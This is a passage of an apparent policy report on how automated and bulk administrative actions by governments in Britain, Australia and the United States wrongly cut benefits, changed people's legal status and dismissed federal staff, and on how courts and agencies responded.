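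HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 families in about three months. By April 2026 it had found 59% of them (about 14,000) eligible and 38% ineligible, with the rest undecided. The National Audit Office's press release gives a lower figure of more than 8,000 genuine claimants suspended without warning. That figure probably excludes the 5,327 families whose payments HMRC restored after it brought back a simpler payroll check. Adding them brings it to about 14,000.

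HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff had made each suspension by hand. But the temporary workers acted on the travel data without the record most likely to contradict it, and a person who has only the data the software used will usually make the same mistakes.

The National Audit Office still considers the method worth pursuing. HMRC estimates that the launch saved £60 million, and about 9,000 of the families were not entitled to the money. When HMRC restarted in March 2026, it reinstated the early payroll check, opened only 50 new cases a week and gave parents a month to reply before stopping any payment.

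### When Parliament adds a question and the software does not ask it

Australia had a second failure while the Robodebt inquiry was still under way. Australians on unemployment benefit must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised people who miss these tasks, first with demerit points. If they keep missing tasks, they lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and then the whole benefit. After that, they must wait four weeks and apply again.

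The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how the last of these penalties became unlawful. An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the law required the official to cancel the payment. When the official recorded the failure, the computer cancelled the payment immediately. This process skipped no required decision, because the law left nothing else to decide.

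In April 2022 Parliament replaced "must" with "may", so the official now also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response, for instance when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up in the afternoon. Nobody changed the software or the instructions to staff, so the computer still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no excuse.

The department responsible, Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), said that its policy staff thought its lawyers knew the process was automated, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Australian law allows computer programs to make social security decisions, so automation was not unlawful in itself. An official had examined each person's excuse, so the decisions were not fully automated, but nobody had considered the question that Parliament had added.

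DEWR's secretary, its most senior official, paused these cancellations in July 2024, 27 months after the change in the law. The department did not tell the Ombudsman until that November. By then it had made 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Indigenous Australians made up 46% of those affected but 16% of the people using the employment service.

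Many more people lost payments under another rule, which lets the department cancel a suspended payment if the recipient does not get back in touch within four weeks. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) counts more than 80,000 cancellations under the rules concerned in the year before the pause. It also quotes an estimate by Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centres, that about 310,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally. This is a campaigning organisation's own analysis. The Ombudsman's figure of 964 covers only the narrower group.

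By 1 December 2025, the government had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged the process unfair because it made job seekers find old records to claim further losses, even though the department had made the error.

The government has since decided to put more people into the process, and in December 2025 it announced A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers (The Point, 2026). In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promises that officials will consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before they reduce or cancel a payment. Cancellations for repeated failures remain paused until this is in place, which the department's secretary expects in early 2027, according to Duggan's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. The department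 resumed cancellations under the four-week rule on 26 October 2026 and has begun inviting people, in batches, to claim compensation.

Automatic suspensions never stopped. Job seekers received 618,000 suspension notices between July and September 2025, up from 504,000 in the previous quarter, according to the Antipoverty Centre. A suspension is easier to reverse than a cancellation, but people still have to pay rent while their payments are suspended. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that people already facing penalties should ideally have five days to respond before the system suspends their payments.

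### Why the courts came late

To challenge a decision, a person has to understand it. In Britain, HMRC sent parents who had travelled to most European countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. It had not tested the form or asked its own customer service specialists to help write it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that Services Australia's penalty letters did not properly explain the agency's reasons. In such a system an unanswered letter counts against the person who received it, but according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, some Robodebt recipients could not answer their letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress.

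These schemes also shifted the burden of proof to the recipient. A government that claims a debt would ordinarily have to show that the debt exists, but Robodebt calculated a debt and left the recipient to disprove it. HMRC asked parents for return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a letter from their doctor, although a parent who never boarded the plane would have no return ticket.

The High Court ruled that the British government acted unlawfully when it paid part of a tenant's benefit straight to his landlord, for rent and arrears, without asking him first, as reported in Inside Housing's *DWP’s direct payments to landlords from Universal Credit ‘unlawful’, High Court rules*. The court found this procedurally unfair, and the case did not involve faulty software. The tenant was in a genuine dispute with the landlord over the rent, but his only option had been to request a review,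 which could take 50 days or more.

The sums at stake are usually too small to cover a lawyer's fees. British child benefit for one child is £27.05 a week, so a family that went without it for eight weeks was about £216 short. That may be a serious loss to the family, but a court case would cost many times as much. Free appeals exist, but they can be slow. *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes a man whose unemployment benefit was granted on 21 July 2025 and cancelled two days later because he had not agreed a job plan in time. The tribunal ruled on his case almost a year after that.

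Successful appeals did not necessarily stop the system. Australian tribunals rejected income averaging many times, as Community Legal Centres Australia points out, but Robodebt continued. Each decision settled one person's debt and did not bind the department in other cases. The department also did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where a published ruling would have attracted more attention. When Madeleine Masterton, a recipient, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated it to zero before the judge could rule on the method. The decisive order came in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, after the government had conceded.

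An agency that wants to protect a debt scheme has good reason to cancel the debts of people who sue before a court can rule. Suppose it raises 1,000 debts of A$2,000 each and ten people sue. If it cancels those ten debts before judgment, it gives up A$20,000 and can still collect A$1.98 million from everyone else. In a class action, the agency can no longer avoid a ruling by cancelling claimants' debts one at a time, but lawyers need time to find enough people with the same complaint.

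Publicity worked faster than litigation in Britain. HMRC realised something was wrong around the middle of October 2025, as calls from parents increased and newspapers and MPs took up their complaints. It still opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, its busiest week, before it stopped opening cases at the end of the month.

### Where automatic decisions work well

Automation has a much better record when it gives people money. The Dutch child benefit system, run by a different agency from the one behind the childcare affair, starts an application when parents register a birth. Estonia has gone further since 2019. When parents register a birth there, the state's computers work out which family benefits they can receive and send them an offer, which they only have to confirm. This saves parents from having to find out which benefits exist and officials from retyping information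 the state already has.

These systems have an easier task. A birth is a definite event, the rules are simple and the registers are fairly complete. If the software misses an eligible family, the parents can still apply themselves. British officials had no equivalent record of departures, because Britain has no population register and, according to the National Audit Office, its border authorities do not currently collect their own data on people leaving the country.

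An automatic award can still lead to an automatic debt. If a family is paid because of a register entry, and it moves but the register is not updated, it will be overpaid and the state will eventually want the money back. The state can reduce that risk by asking the family before it stops or reclaims a payment, as HMRC now does. Software can also help correct mistakes. Once HMRC had the payroll results, it automatically restored thousands of payments without requiring any documents from the families.

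### The cases compared

| Case | What people no longer did | People and sums | Error rate | Launch to first effective court ruling | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Check pay records before raising a debt | Over 400,000 people; A$1.73 billion in debts | Government cancelled every averaged debt | 4 years 4 months | Refunds, cancelled debts and two settlements |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Judge whether a claimant intended fraud | About 40,000 fully automated findings | About 85% | Nearly 9 years, for the right to seek damages | Reversed findings; $20 million settlement |
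| Home care, Arkansas | Set the hours of care | Cuts of 20–50% for some people | No overall figure | Under 2 years | Judge struck down the rule |
| Home care, Idaho | Set the care budget | About 4,000 people | No overall figure | Under 5 years, for a ruling on the formula itself | New formula under a settlement |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Choose some of the files to examine; staff did most of the rest | Roughly 35,000 families | No single figure | About 6 years from the start of the risk model | €30,000 flat payment, more for larger losses |
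| Targeted Compliance Framework, Australia | Consider whether cancellation was the right response | 964 people; campaigners estimate about 310,000 under wider rules | All 985 decisions unlawful | No ruling; department paused after 27 months | A$872,963.80 repaid by December 2025; further claims open |
| Child benefit, Britain | Check payroll records before suspending | 23,794 families | 59% found eligible | No ruling; HMRC stopped new cases after 3 months | Payments restored; £3,200 in compensation, shared by 51 people |

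## Can a database entry change a person's legal status?

A mistake about someone's legal status is harder to repair than a wrongly stopped benefit, which the agency can pay later, because many other organisations rely on that status. Employers, universities, banks and election offices often check a government database to see whether a person is an authorised worker, a student or an eligible voter. When the entry changes, each may act on the new version without knowing why it changed, as Ana's employer and housing agency did in the invented case.

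A person's legal status normally begins and ends under rules in a statute or regulation, regardless of what a database shows. If a clerk records a living man as dead by mistake, his wife does not legally become a widow, though his pension may stop and his bank card may no longer work. In 2025 the US government changed records like these for thousands of people at a time, and judges had to decide whether it had also changed their legal status.

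### Who terminated the students' records

A foreign student needs a visa to travel to the United States border and ask to come in, and student status to stay and study. A student whose visa has expired can therefore remain lawfully for years. ICE tracks student status in the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS), where universities report enrolment and see whether each record is "active" or "terminated".

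In mid-March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began comparing student records with the National Crime Information Center, a federal police database, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*. The database includes missing persons and people who were arrested but never charged. Andre Watson, the DHS official whose staff did the comparison, described it to Judge Ana Reyes at a hearing recorded in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025).

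Between 10 and 20 federal employees, helped by contractors, ran just under 1.3 million names in batches over two to three weeks and got more than 16,000 hits. After checking that each student was the person in the police record, they sent about 6,400 names to the State Department, which issues visas. One was Akshar Patel, an information systems student in Texas who was weeks from graduating. Police had once stopped him for speeding and cited him for reckless driving, but the case was dismissed.

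| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April, 4:58 p.m. | Watson | Emailed the State Department a spreadsheet of 735 students, including Patel |
| 2 April, 3:35 p.m. | A State Department official | Returned two lists, asked DHS to terminate the students without a valid visa, and asked how to prioritise revoking the others' visas |
| 2 April, 3:50 p.m. | A DHS division chief | Replied that everyone on both lists should be terminated in SEVIS |
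| Afterwards | An unidentified employee or contractor | Marked the records "terminated" and chose a reason from a menu |

The division chief's approval took fifteen minutes, or about 1.2 seconds per student. A later section considers whether bulk approval counts as a decision. Watson insisted that his staff had reviewed the hits case by case, sorting them by charge and outcome. But he testified that the State Department sent back every name, and according to the AIP guide, it is unclear whether the review spared anyone.

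The government's lawyer did not know who had changed Patel's record. The listed reason was "failure to maintain status", with a note about a criminal records check or a revoked visa. Patel had no visa to revoke, because he had entered the country as a visitor and then switched to student status. The lawyer admitted that the reason did not fit. He guessed that somebody had picked it because no other option on the menu had a box for typing in the police match.

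The matching itself was fairly accurate. DHS later found 23 cases in which it had linked a student to another person's police record, about 0.4% of the names it had referred. DHS went wrong by treating a match as a reason to act. Under the regulations, a student loses status on criminal grounds after a conviction for a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than a year. Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, a computer science graduate, had faced a shoplifting charge that prosecutors dropped after she took a course and did community service. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* of March 2026 in her case notes that the agency's spreadsheet listed the charge as "DISMISSED", so a filter for that word would have taken her off the list.

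A government witness in the same case testified that the office running SEVIS had started about six terminations in 2024, typically in emergencies such as a threat to kill a teacher. It made about 5,500 between January and early May 2025. The increase required a batch search, some spreadsheets and a few emails, but no AI.

### What restoring the records did and did not repair

Universities found the changes in SEVIS and told the students, who began to sue. By 29 April there were about 60 cases, some with dozens of plaintiffs. ICE had returned Patel's record to "active" by his first hearing on 16 April. On 25 April, after judges had ruled against it in dozens of cases, the government announced that it would restore the other students' records. An immigration lawyer quoted in Michigan Public's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025) attributed the reversal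 to those losses.

The first restorations were not backdated to the date of termination. The law firm Fredrikson warned that this left a gap in which a student might seem to have had no status. ICE closed the gap in Bushireddy's case with a letter dated 13 May that made her record active from the day ICE had terminated it. But no one can delete a record's history from the system, so a future official who opens hers will see both the termination and the restoration.

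The State Department had also revoked more than 3,000 valid visas based on the lists, and it did not reinstate them. Those students may stay, but if they leave the country they need a new visa to return. Courts generally refuse to review a consular officer's visa decision. An association of universities has tried to get around this by suing over the policy of revoking visas because of police matches, rather than over any single revocation. In March 2026 Patti Saris, a federal judge in Boston, let that suit continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal*.

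Judge Jeffrey White in California issued a nationwide injunction on 22 May 2025 in a group of cases that began with one anonymous student. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump* records that an appeals court upheld the injunction's nationwide reach in August but gave ICE more freedom to arrest students on new and unrelated grounds. In November, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) issued a revised order that still forbids ICE to reverse the restorations for reasons outside the regulations unless the court approves.

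### Did the students ever lose their status?

The government argued that a terminated SEVIS record does not end a student's legal status. It said the record is only a red flag that prompts a school or another agency to look into the student, and that generally only an immigration judge or the agency that handles immigration applications can end student status. Its lawyer told Reyes that Patel had been in the country lawfully all along, that the entry could not have been grounds for deporting him, and that the university decided whether he could attend classes.

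DHS's position that the terminations had no effect on status was hard to reconcile with its own website, which told students with this kind of termination to apply for reinstatement or leave immediately, and warned that they lost their permission to work. The State Department's manual calls SEVIS the definitive record of student status. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan, who decided Bushireddy's case, asked why ICE had carried out the mass terminations if they had no effect on status. Judge Richard Leon dismissed the government's argument with the word "Horsefeathers!" in *Mashatti v. Lyons*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided in July 2026.

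The dispute mattered because the Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge only final agency action, which must have legal consequences. If the entry had no legal effect, the students had nothing to challenge. The government also argued that anyone with an inaccurate record should use the Privacy Act, which lets people have government files corrected, but that law covers only citizens, permanent residents and nationals of certain countries, which do not include India. If both arguments had succeeded, an agency could have caused Bushireddy to lose her job by changing one field, and no court could have ordered it to reverse the change.

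Courts have rejected this reasoning almost everywhere, and students were still winning in the summer of 2026. In June a federal judge in South Dakota ruled for a postdoctoral researcher whose drink-driving charge had been dismissed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Individual Employment Rights/Due Process (D.S.D.)* (2026). The judges relied heavily on how schools, employers and DHS itself treated the entry. On this view, a record that everybody acts on has legal consequences even if no statute gives it any.

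### Living people in the death file

The Social Security Administration keeps a list of people who have died, the Death Master File, so that it does not keep paying them. Banks, credit agencies and other parts of government also check the file. In April 2025 the Administration added more than 6,300 living immigrants to it. They had entered the country on parole, a temporary permission to stay, and had received Social Security numbers so that they could work legally.

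A White House official told Axios that these people were on a terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records (*Social Security is now an immigration enforcement tool*, 2025). The administration gave no evidence for this, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2025). Latin Times' *6,300 Latino Immigrants Listed as 'Dead' by Trump Administration* reports that about 1,000 of them received Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, 41 were drawing unemployment insurance and 22 had student loans.

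In emails released by the Social Security Administration (2025), Leland Dudek, its acting head, justified the move on the grounds that the agency had no proper way to revoke a number it had issued and that the law did not address the matter. He therefore ordered staff to rename the file the "Ineligible Master File" and add the immigrants' details. He wrote that the "financial lives" of the people listed in it would be terminated. Banks that checked the renamed file would still see the same kind of entry as before.

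These people were still legally alive, and an entry in a Social Security file could not end their parole. But the entry could cut them off from lawful work, benefits, bank accounts and credit cards, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the policy. The administration hoped this would persuade them to leave. It planned to extend the policy to everyone with a Social Security number whom it considered to be in the country illegally, the Daily Herald reports.

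Greg Pearre, who ran a large technology staff at the agency, told a superior that the plan was illegal and risked declaring the wrong people dead, according to The Washington Post. Guards escorted him from his office, and the names were added anyway. He could refuse to take part, but adding names in bulk takes so little work that his superiors could easily find someone else to do it.

The agency retreated within three months. It stopped listing the immigrants as dead and marked about 6,300 of them "unverified" in the system that banks use to check Social Security numbers, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported Trump Administration Pushes Social Security Administration to Misclassify Immigrants as Dead*. The new label is less drastic and does not falsely report a death, but a bank may still turn down a customer whose number it cannot verify.

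### Ending parole by email

Sending notices is a separate government function. Many decisions bind a person only after the agency has notified him, and the notice often starts the time limit for an appeal. Software can write and send notices in bulk, but it cannot confirm whether the right person has read them.

From January 2023, migrants in Mexico could book an appointment at the border through CBP One, a phone app run by Customs and Border Protection. More than 900,000 people came in this way, and officers usually gave them parole for up to two years. In April 2025 DHS told many of them, in an email that began "It is time for you to leave the United States," that their parole would end in seven days.

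Some of the emails reached American citizens, including Nicole Micheroni, an American-born immigration lawyer in Massachusetts. Customs and Border Protection explained that it had used the addresses in migrants' files, and that a migrant might have given the address of a citizen who was helping. In such cases, the migrant may have received nothing. The email had no legal effect on Micheroni because a citizen has no parole to lose, but recipients who weren't lawyers might not have realized this.

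The notice mattered more for people who did have parole, because under the regulations written notice ends parole. But an official must first conclude that parole has served its purpose, or that neither humanitarian reasons nor the public interest justifies it any longer. In July 2025, federal judges in Oregon and western New York ruled in favour of parolees whom ICE had detained after they received such emails. The judges held that the law required a decision about each person, and found no sign that anybody had made one.

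Higher courts were more sympathetic to the government in a dispute over a separate parole programme for about 530,000 Cubans, Haitians, Nicaraguans and Venezuelans. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration end the programme while the case continued, and in September the First Circuit held that the law probably allowed DHS to end parole for a whole group at once. The CBP One emails had a further weakness, because they were sent without the finding that must come before a notice. In March 2026 Judge Allison Burroughs in Boston ruled that DHS had violated the statute and its own regulations when it ended the app users' parole.

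### Checking whole rolls for citizenship

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements programme, or SAVE, lets public agencies ask DHS about a person's immigration status. Congress required such a system in 1986, mainly for benefit offices. For most of its history, an official looked up one immigrant at a time, using a DHS-issued number. In spring 2025 DHS made SAVE free for states, let them upload long lists, and connected it to Social Security records so that a search could start from a Social Security number. States could then check native-born citizens as well, and so could check their entire voter rolls.

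Of the roughly 49.5 million voter registrations that states had submitted by early 2026, DHS had referred about 10,000, or 0.02%, for investigation. Texas checked its list of more than 18 million voters and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 "potential noncitizens". County officials wrote to these voters asking for proof of citizenship and said they would cancel the registration of anyone who did not answer within 30 days. In Travis County, which includes Austin, about a quarter of the people flagged had already shown proof of citizenship to the state's driving licence agency.

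Many of the false alarms come from old data. The Social Security Administration did not record citizenship consistently until the early 1980s, and it may not learn when an immigrant becomes a citizen. A naturalised voter may therefore still be listed as a foreigner if she last dealt with the agency before she became a citizen.

Even a small error rate matters in a search for something rare. Suppose a state has five million registered voters, of whom 500 are not citizens. If a check finds all 500 but wrongly flags one citizen in 10,000, its list will also include about 500 citizens. About half the list will then be wrong, even though the check was right about 99.99% of citizens.

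Legally, a SAVE result does not remove anyone from the voter roll. State or county officials have to do that, and federal law bars systematic removals in the last 90 days before a federal election. In practice, an unanswered letter can be enough to remove a voter, much as it was enough for a fraud finding in Michigan's system. Voting rights groups sued over the expanded SAVE database, and in November 2025 Judge Sooknanan declined to suspend it while the case continued, though she doubted that the changes were lawful.

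Agencies run similar checks on benefit rolls. Since August 2025, the federal agency in charge of Medicaid has sent states monthly lists of people whose citizenship or immigration status it could not confirm. The law gives more protection here, because a state cannot lawfully end coverage based on a failed database match alone. It must allow the person a reasonable time to produce documents and cannot cut off coverage in the meantime.

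### Moving data from one agency to another

These checks depend on one agency giving its records to another, which is itself an act of government. The transfer need not change anything in a person's record, and usually nobody tells the person about it. An address that a family gave to get health insurance can become available to immigration officers. This report later covers how officers use such data to choose whom to arrest.

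Federal law treats tax information as confidential, but section 6103 of the tax code allows the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to disclose some of it for criminal investigations. In April 2025 the IRS and DHS signed an agreement relying on this exception. ICE then asked for the addresses of 1.28 million people at once, and in August the IRS supplied around 47,000. The statute requires the requesting agency to provide the taxpayer's name and address, so the agency can confirm an address it already has but cannot use the IRS to find people whose addresses it doesn't know. The IRS answered many ICE requests that contained no usable address.

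Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly in Washington blocked the arrangement for the IRS to give taxpayers' addresses to ICE in November 2025. In February 2026 she found that the IRS had broken the confidentiality law about 42,695 times. The same month, Judge Talwani barred ICE from using the addresses. But in another case that February, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the agreement itself, holding that the statute probably allows the IRS to disclose an address in response to a proper request. The courts have thus objected more to how the agencies transferred the addresses than to immigration authorities receiving them.

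In June 2025 federal health officials gave DHS the records of Medicaid enrollees in several states, including California, Illinois and Washington, and in July they agreed to give ICE access to data on about 79 million people. Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco blocked the sharing in August for the 20 states that had sued. After the government adopted a formal policy, he allowed some sharing to resume from January 2026. ICE could then obtain basic details such as addresses, telephone numbers and immigration status, but no medical information, and nothing about citizens or lawful permanent residents from those states.

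A judge who finds a SEVIS termination unlawful can order ICE to set the record back to "active", which takes a few minutes. Sharing an address that ICE should never have received cannot be undone this way. A judge can order officers not to use the address and to delete it, but by then someone may have copied it into a case file, combined it with other records, or driven past the house. A family that gives up Medicaid because it fears the next data transfer loses its health coverage even if that transfer never happens.

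## Can a government dismiss its own staff through a central system?

A government usually dismisses an employee through its records, too. The agency records that the job has ended, sends a notice, stops the salary, and switches off the badge and email account. Guards have to act only if the employee refuses to leave the building. In early 2025 the Trump administration directed much of this process from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees civil service rules but does not employ most civil servants.

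### The steps of a dismissal

Congress gave the power to hire and fire to the head of each agency. An agency can dismiss a probationary employee, usually someone in the first year of a federal job, with a short letter. Under the regulations in force in February 2025, the letter had to state what was wrong with the person's work or conduct. Abolishing jobs takes more work, because the agency must carry out a reduction in force, the legal term for a layoff. It ranks the affected staff by type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance ratings, and normally gives them 60 days' notice.

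| Step | Usual dismissal of a probationary employee | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| List | A supervisor decides that one person is unsuitable | OPM made agencies list all their probationers and justify keeping any of them |
| Reason | The supervisor's findings about that person | One sentence about performance, which OPM wrote for everybody |
| Notice | The agency writes a letter | The agency fills in the name, job title and date on OPM's template |
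| Timing | The agency chooses | OPM set a deadline of 13 February, then 17 February |
| Pay and access | The agency ends them | The agency still ended them, after up to four weeks of paid leave |

### The February letters

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes the emails behind these dismissals at length. Judge William Alsup wrote it in a case brought by unions, private organisations and the State of Washington. On 20 January, OPM's acting director gave agencies four days to send in their lists. OPM later asked for updates, as often as daily, on whom each agency had dismissed and whom it planned to keep. Agencies had to justify keeping an employee but not dismissing one, a shift in the burden of proof much like the one under Robodebt.

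The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had 20 probationary employees. Its chair told OPM in January that the board had decided to keep them all. In February she wrote again to say that 13 of them were working on the airliner collision in Washington, four on a crash in Philadelphia and two on the bridge collapse in Baltimore. An OPM adviser replied that it was "[f]ine to exempt them".

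In OPM's template letter, the agency told each recipient that it had based its decision on their performance. Agencies could produce the letters without AI, using a word processor and a list of names. OPM insisted that the letters cite performance or conduct, but told agencies that they didn't need an earlier appraisal to support the claim. In its internal emails, OPM asked only whether the job was "mission-critical". Agencies dismissed 25,406 probationers in less than a month, and Alsup found no mention in the government's records of a performance problem for any of them.

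The government argued that OPM had only given guidance, and pointed out that the Justice Department had kept all of its roughly 10,000 probationers. Alsup replied that the department had needed OPM's permission. OPM had also advised agencies about probation in 2023, but it had not demanded lists, set a deadline or supplied a ready-made reason for dismissal. Alsup did accept that OPM had left agencies some choice, such as whether to spare disabled veterans.

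### What software did, and what people only reported

OPM's first mass approach to staff was a resignation offer, emailed to employees across the government in late January with the subject line "Fork in the Road". It offered those who resigned pay until the end of September. To accept, an employee only had to reply with the word "Resign".

Wired reported that staff linked to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, used a language model to sort federal employees' replies to a resignation offer. According to beSpacific's *DOGE Used a Meta AI Model to Review Emails From Federal Workers*, which quotes the article, Wired had seen materials showing that the staff tested and used Meta's Llama 2 model at the Office of Personnel Management. This is reasonably good evidence that they used the model, but sorting the replies was clerical work, because the employees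 had already decided whether to leave.

The evidence for a second use is weaker. In February OPM asked staff to list their work from the past week. Three sources expected a language model to use the answers to judge whether each person's work was mission-critical, according to NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*. Musk denied that this would happen, as Baio reports in *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees's responses*. Rozenshtein treats it as fact in his lecture.

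Reporters also learned that DOGE engineers were changing AutoRIF, a roughly twenty-year-old Defense Department program. It lists employees in the order an agency would lay them off, according to SAN's *DOGE altering 20-year-old DOD software to automate firing of workers*. The ranking follows fixed criteria, so it is as easy to automate as a Dutch student grant. However, a former personnel official quoted by Raw Story said OPM's guidance required staff to confirm all the data by hand and allowed employees to inspect the lists.

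In May 2025, four anonymous sources told Reuters, in a report carried by DZRH, that OPM had built a faster, web-based version of AutoRIF. OPM had renamed it the "Workforce Reshaping Tool" and was about to offer it to agencies. Two months earlier, Kunkler (2025) had noted in *Seems a bit DOGE-y* that nobody outside knew how the engineers had changed AutoRIF. These reports describe software in preparation and do not show that it selected anyone for an actual layoff.

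DOGE's access to personnel records is better documented. In October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had broken privacy law by giving 20 people linked to DOGE access to at least 14 of its systems, according to MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access*. Nearly all 20 people received administrator rights, while some of OPM's career database administrators temporarily lost their access. An internal investigation found no evidence that DOGE staff had copied the plaintiffs' personal data out of the systems. Cote has not yet decided on a remedy, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*.

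### The orders to take people back

On 13 March 2025 Alsup ordered six agencies to offer thousands of dismissed workers their jobs back. He said from the bench that the government knew the claim about performance was a lie, as Michigan Public (2025) reports. The same day, in a case brought by states, Judge James Bredar in Maryland issued a temporary order covering 18 agencies. Those agencies had dismissed more than 24,000 probationary workers, according to court documents cited in UA.News' *US federal workforce falls to lowest level since 1965*.

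Agencies soon told the courts that they were bringing most of these people back, but they put many of them on paid leave. Alsup objected because the organisations that had sued wanted public services restored, and employees on leave could not reopen parks or answer veterans' calls.

On 8 April the Supreme Court suspended Alsup's order because the nonprofit organisations had probably not shown they had the right to sue. It did not rule on whether the firings were lawful. A federal appeals court suspended the Maryland order the next day, also because of doubts about the plaintiffs' right to sue. Agencies could then dismiss the reinstated employees again.

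The Supreme Court's order of 8 July concerned ordinary layoffs, not the firing of probationers. Judge Susan Illston in San Francisco had stopped large staff cuts at about twenty agencies. The Court let the administration go ahead because it thought the president's order to plan the cuts was probably lawful. It expressed no view on any particular agency's plan, so unions could still challenge the plans one by one.

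### Why reinstatement does not put a person back

In his final ruling, on 12 September 2025, Alsup held that OPM had used a power Congress had given to the agencies, and that the dismissals it had ordered were unlawful. He wrote that he would normally have returned the employees to their posts. He did not, because he expected the Supreme Court to overrule him and because too much had changed. Many employees had found other jobs, and agencies had reorganised, so some of the old posts no longer existed.

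The judge instead ordered changes to the records, which did not give anyone a job. Agencies had to correct the personnel files and send each person a letter saying that performance was not the reason for the dismissal. An agency could avoid this only by swearing, with supporting documents, that it had assessed the person individually. Some agencies had used an earlier round of letters to argue with the court, so he banned them from adding their opinions this time. He also barred agencies from backdating a second dismissal to the date of the first, which would have removed the weeks of reinstatement from an employee's record.

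Even a willing agency can find it hard to reverse a dismissal quickly. In February 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, withdrew most of its dismissals within about a day, but struggled to reach some of the employees because it had already cut off their work email. In October the health department mistakenly sent layoff notices to hundreds of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an official blamed a coding error. These mistakes were caught quickly because somebody noticed that essential work had stopped or that the wrong office had received the notices. An agency may take longer to notice a mistaken dismissal when the employee's work is less visible.

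The government appealed against Alsup's ruling. At a hearing on 28 August 2026, it argued that OPM had acted within its powers and that the workers were "simply out of luck", according to Atkins (2026), in *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*. The appeal still appeared undecided in mid-November.

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, held that it could not review individual claims from probationers dismissed by the Interior Department and the Department of Homeland Security because the dismissals were not reductions in force (layoffs). In Doubleday's *Fired DHS, Interior probationary workers challenge MSPB ruling* (2026), the workers' lawyers complain that the government is using its own failure to follow the layoff rules to argue that nobody can challenge the dismissals. They have taken the case to a federal appeals court.

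### Layoffs during the shutdown

The government tried again when its funding lapsed on 1 October 2025. The White House budget office had told agencies to consider layoffs in programmes that had lost their funding and did not fit the president's priorities. Illston blocked the layoffs two weeks later. She pointed to the many errors described in the unions' evidence, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report. The same day, the budget director, Russell Vought, predicted that layoffs could more than double from the 4,100 the government had reported.

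Agency filings later listed 3,605 layoff notices, more than 1,300 of them at the tax service, according to Federal News Network's *More than 3,600 feds get notice their shutdown RIFs are rescinded* (2025). Common Dreams' *'Working People Won'* gives a total of about 4,200. In November, Congress cancelled the notices in the law that reopened the government and temporarily banned agencies from spending money on further layoffs. By the end of that week, agencies had told the employees their notices were void. The Education Department argued that the law did not protect 299 of its civil rights staff, because it had first sent their notices in March.

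These employees did better than the probationers because Illston acted before most of them left and Congress declared that their notices had no effect. According to SEIU's *Unions Win Withdrawal of Shutdown Mass Firing Orders* (2026), she later ordered agencies to reinstate those who had already gone. Under a settlement the unions reached in September 2026, the government must withdraw the shutdown guidance and remove the permission for layoffs from agencies' shutdown plans. An agency can restore that permission by giving the unions 30 days' notice, so the settlement mainly gives them time to go to court.

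Illston also ruled in September 2026 that Homeland Security had unlawfully planned to halve FEMA's staff. She wrote that the figure seemed to have been "pulled from thin air", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts* (2026). The government had not carried out the full cut, and FEMA had already rehired some of the workers it had let go.

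### Can an order from the top skip the steps?

Two other rulings in 2026 concerned whether the president or an agency head can skip steps that a lower official would have to follow. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence tried to dismiss officers who had temporarily worked on diversity programmes, arguing that their directors had wide discretion to dismiss staff. In July a federal appeals court held that the officers could still seek reassignment and appeal, even if the instruction came "from the top" (quoted in Law&Crime, *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*). In November all but one of the court's judges declined to rehear the case (Varona, 2026, *4th Circ. Keeps CIA Officers' Appeal Rights In DEI Firing Suit*).

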